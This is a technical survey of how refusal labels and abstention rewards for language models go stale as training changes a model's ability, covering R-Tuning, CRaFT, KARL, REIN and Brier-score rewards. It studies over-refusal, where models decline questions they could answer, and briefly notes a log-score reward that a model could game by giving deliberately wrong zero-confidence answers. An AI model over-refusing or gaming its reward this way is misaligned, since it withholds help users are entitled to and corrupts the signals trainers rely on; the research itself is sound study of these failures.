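# Training targets that must anticipate a learner's changing capabilities

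## What a training target is, and when it depends on the learner's ability

A training target is the label, probability distribution or reward that training pushes a machine-learning model towards. Most targets don't depend on the model's ability. The sum of 17 and 25 is 42 however capable the model is. Other targets are right only for a learner of a certain ability. "I don't know" is a good answer from a model that would otherwise guess wrongly, but not from one that would answer correctly. Similarly, a practice problem is useful while the learner solves it some of the time. Because training changes the learner's ability, such targets can go out of date while they are still in use.

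Researchers have described this problem in several ways. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call it "dynamic conflict" between a model's labels and its growing knowledge. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, write about stale estimates of how hard a problem is.

### How a target acts on a model

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Given a text, it assigns a score (a logit) to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and converts the scores into probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies texts, each with the desired continuation, called the label. A loss function measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label, and a gradient step changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss.

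The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the sum, over all options k, of q(k) log p(k), where q(k) is the target's probability for option k and p(k) is the model's. Its gradient on the logit of option k is p(k) − q(k), which, as *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) notes, always lies between −1 and 1. Treat "I don't know" as a single option, and suppose the model gives it probability 0.1 where the label gives it 1. The gradient is −0.9, so the training step raises the logit. The gradient shrinks as the model's probability nears the target and is zero when the two are equal. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the formula also holds for a target that spreads its probability over several options, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The formula is the same whether or not q is still a sensible target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q(k)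 log(q(k)/p(k)), measures how far p is from q, and for a fixed target it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own response instead of copying a given continuation, and receives a reward for that response. The model is called the policy, and the response is called a rollout. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the later training of language models into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (where the reward usually comes from a learned model of human preferences) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (where a program checks the answer). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, summarizes what these three stages teach as form, taste and judgment.

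The success rate p_t(x) is the probability that the policy at training step t solves problem x. Li and colleagues define the difficulty of a problem as 1 − p_t(x), so a problem is hard or easy only relative to a particular policy at a particular training step. Because p_t(x) can't be observed directly, they estimate it from 8 sampled responses during training and from 32 when they analyse a run afterwards.

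Much recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of rollouts for each question (64 in the original experiments), scores them, and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely. If two of ten rollouts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right rollout has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage and the gradient are zero, as *DAPO* (2025) points out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a "silent group". GRPO also adds a KL-divergence penalty that keeps the policy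 near a reference model.

The last term is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Fine-tuning changes a model's calibration. In one setting of *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning made the Brier score 14.7 points worse. The change happens over the course of training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through ten passes over their training data and found that the quality of a confidence score could drop sharply from one pass to the next.

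### Ability-relative and stale targets

A rule g(x, a) sets the training target, where x is the question and a is the learner's ability. The target is ability-relative if g changes with a. Suppose a trainer computes the target at step s, when the ability is a_s, and still uses it at step t, when the ability is a_t. The target is stale to the extent that g(x, a_s) differs from g(x, a_t). If the question is an arithmetic sum, g doesn't depend on a, so the target never goes stale.

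The learner's ability, a, varies from problem to problem and can fall as well as rise during training. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 school mathematics problems through a GRPO run. The mean success rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798, but for 53% of the problems the success rate changed direction at least once, counting only moves of 0.125 or more. A target can therefore go stale and later become right again, so staleness has to be judged separately for each problem.

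Refusal labels are one example. For open-ended questions, Zhu and colleagues sample ten answers from the initial model and calculate the share that match the reference answer. If the share falls below a threshold, they replace the reference answer in the training data with "I don't know". With a threshold of one half, a question that the model initially answers correctly 2 times in 10 gets the refusal label. Suppose that partway through training, the model can answer it correctly 7 times in 10. The same rule would now keep the reference answer, but the training data still contains "I don't know", and each gradient step on that example still pushes the probability of refusing towards 1. If the model learns to refuse, it will turn down a question that it would usually have answered correctly.

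How much the targets go out of date depends on the rule that sets them as well as on the learner. If the model's accuracy on the question had risen from 6 in 10 to 9 in 10, the refusal rule would have given the same target both times, but a target for the model's stated confidence would have moved from 0.6 to 0.9. When ability changes, a threshold rule's targets become wrong only for questions that cross the threshold, while graded targets become slightly wrong for almost every question.

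### Three remedies

The obvious remedy is to measure the learner again during training and update the target. GRPO does this at every step, using rollouts that the policy has just produced. A right answer to the example question has an advantage of 2 when only two rollouts in ten succeed and about 0.65 when seven do. Recomputing stored labels takes more compute. With ten thousand questions and ten samples each, every refresh requires a hundred thousand generations, and the labels become outdated again between refreshes.

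A trainer can instead set the target by forecasting what the learner will be able to do. To make this forecast, Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on questions it already answers correctly and with certainty, then measure how its correctness on the other questions has changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, correctness rose for 69% of the samples that had started below 0.5. This shows that the drift is widespread, but the figure counts any rise, however small. A question whose correctness rises from 0.1 to 0.2 should still be labeled "I don't know" under a threshold of 0.5, so the share of labels that had become wrong must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

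The remaining remedy is a fixed rule whose best response moves with ability. The Brier score is the standard example. Let the model state a confidence c along with its answer, and let the penalty be the squared gap between c and the outcome. If the model is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²,

which is smallest at c = p. For the example question the best confidence is 0.2 at the start and 0.7 later, and the trainer has changed nothing and measured nothing. A model that goes on stating 0.2 after its success rate has reached 0.7 pays 0.46 on average, where honest confidence would cost 0.21. The rule does need a way to check each answer, and it needs fresh answers: outcomes recorded from an old policy would bring the staleness straight back. It also guarantees only that the best response moves. Whether the learner keeps up with it is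 an empirical matter.

### Which moment the target should fit

The definition of staleness compares the target with the learner's ability at the current step, t. This is the right comparison when the target sets the pace of learning, as the choice of practice problems does. Even an accurate forecast of the learner's final ability would be the wrong target in that case. Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time today and will solve it half the time at the end of training. With eight rollouts per group, about 85% of the problem's groups today will contain only failures, and the policy will learn nothing from them.

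A refusal or a stated confidence is different because it describes the model itself and will be used after training ends, so its accuracy at step 500 of 5,000 doesn't matter in itself. Recomputing the targets during training still produces the right ones eventually, since the last labels describe a nearly finished model, but by then the early labels have taught habits that the later ones must undo. Anticipating the model's final ability aims the targets at the finished model from the start, but this is circular because that ability depends on training, which includes the targets. Training a model to refuse a question may well stop it from learning the answer, and a trial run without refusals cannot reveal that effect.

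Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They train models to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. For most tasks, they measure the initial model's behaviour once to produce the training labels, but they evaluate the trained model's answers against its own behaviour after training.

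To see whether this mattered, they had Llama-3.1-8B predict how likely an edit was to flip its answer, and periodically remeasured a sample of the labels on the current model during training. They scored the result by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training method | No refresh | With refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, training text includes the model's earlier responses | 0.731 | 0.718 to 0.725 |
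| Supervised, label only | 0.667 | 0.633 to 0.693 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.700 | 0.506 to 0.665 |

In the supervised runs that included the earlier responses, refreshing added 25 to 60% to the running time with no benefit. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the model's behaviour having drifted too little after about 250 steps for new labels to differ much from old ones. This is plausible because they trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters), which leave most of the model's behaviour intact. But it does not explain the reinforcement-learning results. Fresher labels should have suited the evaluated model better, yet the runs that refreshed more records at a time generally did worse, so something other than staleness must have affected them. The experiment is good evidence that a target can be out of date in principle but harmless in practice, though it provides almost no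 evidence about runs that change the learner a great deal.

One of their tasks avoids this problem because it has no stored labels that could become outdated as the model changes. The model must write an edit that would change its own answer, and the training code immediately tests each proposed edit against a fixed rule, which is that the edit must work.

### Problems that look similar

Label noise also gives a model wrong targets, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) observes that a network trained for long enough will fit them. Unlike a stale target, a noisy label is wrong from the start and for every learner. The refusal example contains some noise too, because a question with a true success rate of 0.6 has about a 17% chance of four or fewer successes in ten samples, which would wrongly make its target "I don't know". Taking more samples from the initial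 model would fix this noise but not the staleness.

Stale labels also differ from random label errors, which partly cancel out. Stale refusals all err in the same direction, on exactly the questions the model has just learned to answer. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) randomly flipped training labels for a model that checks whether a stored answer fits a new query, and fine-tuning still helped with up to roughly 30% of the labels wrong. That result is not a reason to expect the same tolerance for stale labels.

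Targets can also go out of date because the world changes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) studies chains of models that learn from their predecessors while facts change at a set rate, and finds that outdated answers become more common as the rate rises. In this setting, the correct target depends on the date. If a target would still become wrong after training stopped, the cause is a change in the world rather than in the learner.

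An ability-relative target is one whose correct value changes as the learner does. Q-learning, a classic method of reinforcement learning, is the hardest case to distinguish, because its targets change during training but the correct values do not. It estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which it takes from the learner's own current estimates. The target therefore shifts whenever the estimates do, and programmers often compute it from a frozen older copy of the network to keep it steady. But it approximates the value of acting optimally, which the environment fixes. *STEAM* (2026), a system that matches drone photographs to satellite images using labels it generates itself, also has fixed correct answers. It discards labels that have gone too long without fresh support, but the correct satellite image for each photograph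 stays the same. The value function in PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO descends, does have an ability-relative target. It predicts the reward that the current policy will earn, so its correct value changes with the policy, and PPO has to keep training it alongside the policy.

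## "I don't know" labels fixed before training

Language models often make up answers to questions they can't answer correctly. Refusal-aware instruction tuning is meant to prevent this by training them on examples of refusal. The trainer asks the initial model every question in a training set, keeps the reference answers to the questions the model gets right, replaces the other answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. The labels reflect which questions the model could answer before training, and they don't change during training.

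### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *R-Tuning*. They asked the model each question once, compared its answer with the reference, and tried two kinds of label. In their main version, every training text contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. In a variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. They preferred the main version because the variant discards correct answers the model could have learned from. But the main version can make its labels outdated, because it teaches the model an answer while labelling the model as unsure of it.

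They tested the variant on ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts such as a person's citizenship. The trained models answered about 44% of the test questions and got 83 to 87% of those right. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all test questions answered correctly, which can be compared with the same model before fine-tuning and after ordinary fine-tuning without refusals:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with refusals |
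|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 36% | 61% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 38% | 64% | 38% |
| LLaMA-13B | 42% | 67% | 38% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added about 25 points, while the models trained to refuse ended up roughly where they had started. Stale labels would produce this pattern, because they teach the model to refuse whatever it couldn't answer before training. But ordinary fine-tuning also showed the model the reference answer to every training question and gave it practice at guessing common answers, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from knowledge that the refusal labels suppressed.

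### Static and dynamic conflict

Zhu and colleagues, who call their method CRaFT, set out to explain over-refusal, in which a model refuses questions it could have answered correctly. They cite a case in which refusal training cut accuracy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the labels.

Static conflict occurs when similar questions get opposite labels. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model answers "Chicago" both when asked which city has O'Hare airport and when asked which city has Chicago Rockford airport. The O'Hare question keeps its answer, and the Rockford question gets the refusal label. The model represents the two questions almost identically, so training it to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. To measure how common this is, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representation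 of each refusal question with those of the questions that kept their answers. They found many refusal questions whose closest match had a cosine similarity above 0.97.

Their remedy is to consider certainty as well as correctness. They calculate certainty from the entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options for multiple-choice questions, and from the similarity among ten sampled answers for open-ended ones. They keep the answers the model is most certain about and put refusal labels on the questions it is least certain about, which moves the two groups further apart. Static conflict would arise even in a model whose ability never changed, so it is unrelated to staleness.

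Dynamic conflict occurs when an "I don't know" label becomes outdated as the model changes. In one example, the initial model is asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" and wrongly answers one. During training it starts giving the right answer, three, but the label is still "I don't know".

### Rehearsal training as a forecast

CRaFT handles dynamic conflict by using the trial fine-tuning run described earlier to forecast how the model's correctness on each question will change. Zhu and colleagues call this run rehearsal training and use about 1,000 questions that the initial model already answers correctly with near certainty. The forecast is Δμ = μ′ − μ, where μ and μ′ are the model's correctness on a question before and after rehearsal. The researchers reason that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, so a run that adds no new facts should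 show which answers further fine-tuning will bring out.

With Llama-3-8B, correctness rose for 3,571 of the 5,175 MMLU questions that had started below 0.5, the 69% mentioned earlier. Zhu and colleagues report in their appendix that on TriviaQA it rose for only 5,034 of 42,457, or 12%. Part of the gap probably comes from how they measure correctness. On MMLU it is the probability of the right letter, which can rise slightly because the model has become less sure of a wrong one. On TriviaQA it is the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference, so correctness on a question that starts at zero rises only if the model later gives at least one right answer. For factual questions, the TriviaQA figure is probably the better guide to how many labels are at risk.

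The forecast feeds into a rule for building the training data, with a correctness threshold τ:

- If μ is at least τ, the question can keep its reference answer.
- If μ is below τ and Δμ is negative, the question can get the label "I don't know".
- If μ is below τ and Δμ is zero or positive, the question is left out.

Zhu and colleagues then select 5,000 training examples from MMLU and 10,000 from TriviaQA by certainty, with four refusals for every answer. Leaving a question out is a cautious way to act on a forecast, because a mistaken forecast then removes one training example instead of creating a wrong label.

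Read literally, the published rule excludes open-ended questions that the model never answers correctly, because their μ is 0 and their correctness can't fall. Yet these are the questions that most deserve a refusal label. The rule also may not supply enough refusals. On MMLU, a threshold of 0.5 would leave at most 1,604 refusal candidates for Llama-3, but the recipe calls for 4,000. Either the threshold was higher or CRaFT trained on fewer refusals than the methods it was compared with, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forecast.

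### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues also propose a new measure. Let C and W be the shares of test questions that the trained model answers correctly and wrongly, and C₀ and W₀ the same shares for the initial model. They define the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) as a ratio of areas, which simplifies to

THS = C − W × C₀/W₀.

The initial model and a model that refuses everything both score 0, and a model that answers everything correctly scores 1 (100 in the results below). On MMLU, the initial Llama-3 gets 66.8% right and 33.1% wrong, so each wrong answer cancels about two right ones.

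Several older measures sort the test questions into known and unknown according to the initial model's answers, and reward the trained model for refusing the unknown ones. Zhu and colleagues object that training makes this sorting outdated, so the evaluation can be outdated as well as the labels. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) still defines known and unknown questions by the initial model's performance. THS avoids the problem because it uses only overall shares.

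But THS favours refusal when the initial model is accurate. Answering a question with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) × C₀/W₀ to the expected score. This is negative whenever p is below the initial model's accuracy, assuming that model answered everything. On MMLU, Llama-3 therefore raises its expected score by refusing any question it has less than a 67% chance of getting right, including many it would usually answer correctly.

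### What the forecast added

The table gives each method's THS, with the percentage of questions refused in brackets. The baseline chooses labels by correctness alone. The models trained on MMLU were also tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and those trained on TriviaQA were also tested on Natural Questions, which come from real web searches.

| Model and test | Baseline | CRaFT | CRaFT without forecast | CRaFT without certainty |
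|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 11.3 (15.9) | 12.5 (19.7) | 13.0 (29.3) | 11.5 (29.5) |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 11.1 (6.1) | 12.6 (9.4) | 13.5 (16.3) | 13.9 (14.6) |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 19.7 (40.4) | 23.3 (48.6) | 21.1 (34.3) | 20.1 (45.8) |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 4.7 (56.2) | 6.5 (61.8) | 5.2 (40.0) | 5.4 (63.3) |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 20.4 (14.5) | 34.0 (37.1) | 27.2 (27.2) | 25.0 (19.5) |
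| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 12.2 (4.4) | 21.4 (13.2) | 13.9 (9.3) | 6.5 (4.5) |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 18.8 (41.4) | 21.5 (45.6) | 12.8 (32.9) | 20.5 (45.8) |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | −0.1 (57.2) | 0.4 (53.5) | −5.8 (36.1) | −0.1 (60.7) |

CRaFT beat the baseline in all eight rows. On Natural Questions, however, the untrained Llama-3 scored 5.0 when told to say "I don't know" if unsure, compared with 0.4 for CRaFT. Dropping the forecast lowered the score in six rows and raised it by 0.5 and 0.9 points in the other two, both multiple-choice tests of Llama-2. Those gains are too small to mean much, because the limited number of test questions alone gives each score a standard error of two to three points. Llama-3's scores fell by more, 6 to 9 points.

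The refusal rates make these gains harder to interpret. In every row, the version of CRaFT that refused more, with or without the forecast, also scored higher. So the filter, which was meant to remove unjustified refusal labels, mostly helped by producing more refusals.

The same problem affects the claim that CRaFT reduces over-refusal. On MMLU with Llama-3, CRaFT scores 34.0 against the baseline's 20.4, but it refuses 37% of questions against 14.5%. It gives 12.0 points fewer wrong answers and 10.6 points fewer right ones. In this score, each wrong answer cancels out two right ones. If it cancelled out only one, the scores would be almost level, at 43.7 and 42.3. CRaFT answers fewer questions correctly than the baseline in seven of the table's eight rows. Its refusals are selective, since 85% of the MMLU answers it does give are right, against 75% for the baseline. The evidence shows that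 CRaFT makes fewer errors, but doesn't show that it reduces over-refusal. Comparing the methods at equal refusal rates would show whether CRaFT is better at distinguishing questions the model can answer from those it can't, or is just more cautious.

### The rehearsal run predicts a different learner

The main objection to the forecast is that the rehearsal run and the real run train the model on different things. Rehearsal uses about 1,000 questions with their answers and no refusals. The real run uses five to ten times as many examples, and under the stated recipe four-fifths of them are refusals. For Llama-3 on TriviaQA, the peak learning rate was also eight times higher in the real run. A model that starts answering a question correctly in rehearsal may never do so in the real run, where it is learning mostly to refuse. Measuring correctness during the real run and comparing it with the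 forecast would test this directly, but Zhu and colleagues evaluate the forecast only through the final scores.

Those scores depend on the size of the rehearsal set. On MMLU with Llama-3, CRaFT scored 27.7 with 200 rehearsal questions, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629, compared with 27.2 without a forecast. The main results use 1,000, the best-scoring of the four sizes. Nearly the same number of low-scoring questions were forecast to improve at each size, so the differences in score must come from which questions those were or from chance differences between runs.

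Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, provide better evidence about what fine-tuning does to knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-M each factual question 170 times, with varied prompts, and sorted the questions into four groups. The model's most likely answer was always right for "highly known" facts and sometimes right for "maybe known" ones. For "weakly known" facts only random sampling ever produced the right answer, and for "unknown" facts nothing did. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each group and tested it on new questions. These are the accuracies at the best point in training:

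| Fine-tuned on | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Maybe known | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |

The top row is the closest match to a rehearsal run. Fine-tuning on other questions almost never made an unknown fact answerable, so a refusal label on such a fact is unlikely to become outdated. Labels on partly known facts are at risk, and accuracy on those facts depends on the training data. For maybe-known facts, it ranged from 52.9% to 69.9%. A forecast based on highly known questions can therefore be off by several points in either direction, even before refusals are added to the training data.

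Gekhman and colleagues also found that models learn unknown facts slowly, and that learning them increases errors about other facts. In a preliminary experiment, they relabelled the unknown facts, which made up half of the training set, as "I don't know". With the original labels, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best checkpoint to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. With the refusal labels, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8%, while the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. Right answers therefore fell from about 36% to 34% of all questions. Fixed refusal labels did little further damage over very long training when they covered only facts that the model never got right.

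### Later methods

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) comes close to this restriction. Its knowledge-weighted fine-tuning samples five answers to each question from the base model and calculates the fraction k that are right. Each example gets a weight of (5k + 1)/6, so a question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it always gets wrong. The training text includes an "I don't know" marker only when all five answers are wrong, and the marker follows the correct answer instead of replacing it.

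With Llama-3.2-3B on HaluEval, a general question-answering set, 11% of the model's correct answers carried an unnecessary marker, compared with 50% under R-Tuning. Accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method calculates k once, before training, so it doesn't track changes during training. But it limits the harm from stale labels, because few questions with a k of zero will become answerable, and the user still sees the answer when the marker is wrong. One weakness is that the method takes only five samples per question, and a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly will fail all five about a third of the time.

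In *GRAIT*, a follow-up to CRaFT, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) choose refusal examples by their gradients. They favour questions whose refusal labels push the model in the same direction as the average refusal label, and give more weight to those that push it less towards refusing questions it can answer. GRAIT beat CRaFT in seven of eight comparisons. On MMLU with Llama-3, it scored 36.4 against 34.0, though it refused even more questions (43%). Removing the weights lowered that score by 0.9 points, while choosing the refusal examples by correctness alone, as R-Tuning does, lowered it by 15.5. The gradients come from the initial model and change as it trains, so they can become outdated, just as the labels can. The paper lists its static view of training as a limitation.

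*GRAIT* also shows how much these results depend on the training method. CRaFT's TriviaQA experiments updated all of the model's parameters. When *GRAIT* repeated them with LoRA adapters, CRaFT's score with Llama-3 dropped from 21.5 to 2.0, and the correctness-only baseline's dropped from 18.8 to −0.5. CRaFT kept its lead of two to three points, but the change of training method affected the scores far more than the forecast-based labels did.

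All of these experiments used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Most had between 3 and 13 billion parameters, and the Llama models in the CRaFT and GRAIT comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models know more of the answers at the start and may change differently during fine-tuning, so the size of the staleness problem and the value of a forecast may not carry over to them. CRaFT is still used in research; *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used it to build refusal-tuned models in three model families. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds its training data from the model's internal beliefs, to avoid both excessive refusal and invented answers. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), how refusal behaviour develops during ordinary fine-tuning is still poorly understood. The paper traces this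 behaviour to individual training examples and compares deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their answers. Unlike some reinforcement-learning methods, none of the fixed-label methods tested here measures the model again after training begins.

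## Rewards for abstaining that follow the model's current knowledge

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without fixed refusal labels. The model already attempts each question several times during training, which gives the trainer fresh evidence of what it knows. One approach is to use these attempts to estimate whether the model currently knows the answer, then reward or penalize "I don't know" accordingly. Another is to set fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, chosen so that the behaviour with the highest expected reward changes as the model improves.

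### Judging a question from a group of rollouts

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. The policy samples eight responses to each question, and a judge model compares them with the dataset's reference answer. A question counts as solvable if at least one response is right. For solvable questions, right responses earn +1, while wrong responses and abstentions earn −1. For other questions, abstentions earn +1 and wrong responses earn −1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. Training made a single pass over 19,200 questions, so KARL calculated each target just before using it and never had to refresh an old one.

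The table shows the percentage of test questions from Natural Questions that each model got right and wrong. The models abstained on the rest. The fixed reward, from an earlier method called TruthRL, is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, right | Llama-3.1-8B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, right | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 44.5 |
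| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, no credit for abstaining | 56.3 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 63.0 |
| GRPO, fixed reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

With Llama, KARL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning's fixed labels. Compared with the fixed reward, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so the better method depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, KARL scores 26.0 with Llama against the fixed reward's 23.4, but 2.1 with Qwen against 6.8. If each wrong answer cancels three, KARL trails with both models. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a different reliability score, which puts KARL first in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four datasets). The exception is Qwen on ARC-Challenge, where the fixed reward scored 91.1 and KARL 89.4.

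KARL's reward encourages some of these errors. In a group of eight responses, it rewards abstaining only if none of the other seven is right. If all seven attempt a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, they all fail with probability 0.8⁷, or 21%. KARL therefore penalises abstaining on such a question about 79% of the time, even though most attempts at it are wrong.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, apply a similar test to reasoning problems, with 16 rollouts per question. If at least one rollout is right, the abstention term of their reward is +1 for right answers and −1 for abstentions. If none is right, it is +1 for abstentions. Wrong answers get 0 in both cases. This term has a weight of 4 in the total reward. The total also includes rewards for right answers (with a weight of 8), correct formatting, and a written self-assessment that correctly judges whether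 the draft answer was right.

Training used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the abstention term to otherwise identical training cut wrong answers from 15.2% of the test questions to 9.2%, while right answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%. The full method got 85.0% right and 8.8% wrong, compared with 80.6% and 12.1% for the fixed reward and 68.8% and 12.9% for R-Tuning. Some caution is warranted because the paper prints identical baseline scores on all four benchmarks for two different models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

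### How the verdict depends on sampling

If each rollout is right with probability p, all K rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, 16 rollouts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. REIN would therefore reward abstaining on this question 44% of the time and penalise it the other 56%, even if the model did not change. With KARL's eight rollouts, the chance that all fail is 66%, and with 64 rollouts it is 4%.

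A larger group reduces the noise, but it also lowers the standard for calling a question solvable. A model that succeeds once in 64 attempts hardly knows the answer in a way that is useful to a user. In practice, very small groups did worst. With four rollouts, KARL's Llama model abstained on 57% of questions and got 32% right. With eight, it abstained on 41% and got 43% right, and using sixteen brought no further gain. Huang and colleagues report that REIN's verdicts on GSM8K were 78% accurate with four rollouts and 90% accurate with sixteen.

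Sampling temperature also affects which questions count as solvable. KARL samples at a temperature of 1.0 and REIN at 0.7. The lower temperature concentrates samples on the model's most likely responses, which usually makes a rare right answer rarer. Both methods then test the model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so a question that counted as solvable because of one lucky sample may get a wrong answer every time in testing.

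Abstentions also distort the estimate. If the policy abstains in half of its rollouts on the 5% question, each rollout has a 2.5% chance of being right, and the chance that none of the 16 is right rises from 44% to 67%. The more the policy abstains, the more often the reward favours abstaining.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring the success rate p̂ among attempts only. It starts from the fixed reward and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, which raises that advantage when fewer than half of the attempts succeed and lowers it when more than half do. But under the fixed reward, an attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the two already break even at a 50% success rate. The adjustment changes how strongly training encourages or discourages abstaining but leaves the 50% threshold in place, which may be why it made little difference.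 TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training run of 20 steps.

### A fixed rule with a moving best response

The second approach needs no estimate of what the model knows. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the prompt (here t is a probability, not a training step) and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

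p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The original preprint prints 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Once its chance reaches 90%, answering earns 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. The trainer has changed no label. TruthRL's fixed reward is the same rule with a threshold of 0.5.

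The Brier score, the earlier example of a fixed rule, is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) names the logarithmic and spherical scores as other proper scoring rules. Its training method, RLCR, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier penalty. If the model's stated confidence equals p, the true probability that its answer is correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be right earns the highest expected reward.

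*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this would fail with the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. Under that score, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

Integrating the threshold rule's rewards over thresholds, with suitable weights, gives RLCR's Brier-score reward. Multiplying the rule's rewards by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model with confidence c answers at every threshold below c, and integrating over those thresholds gives c − c²/2 for a right answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is RLCR's reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this result, and *On the effectiveness of reward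 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends it to other ways of weighting the thresholds.

### Training with the threshold rule

Explicit Risk Thresholding, an early attempt to train with this rule, failed. It put a random threshold in each prompt, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

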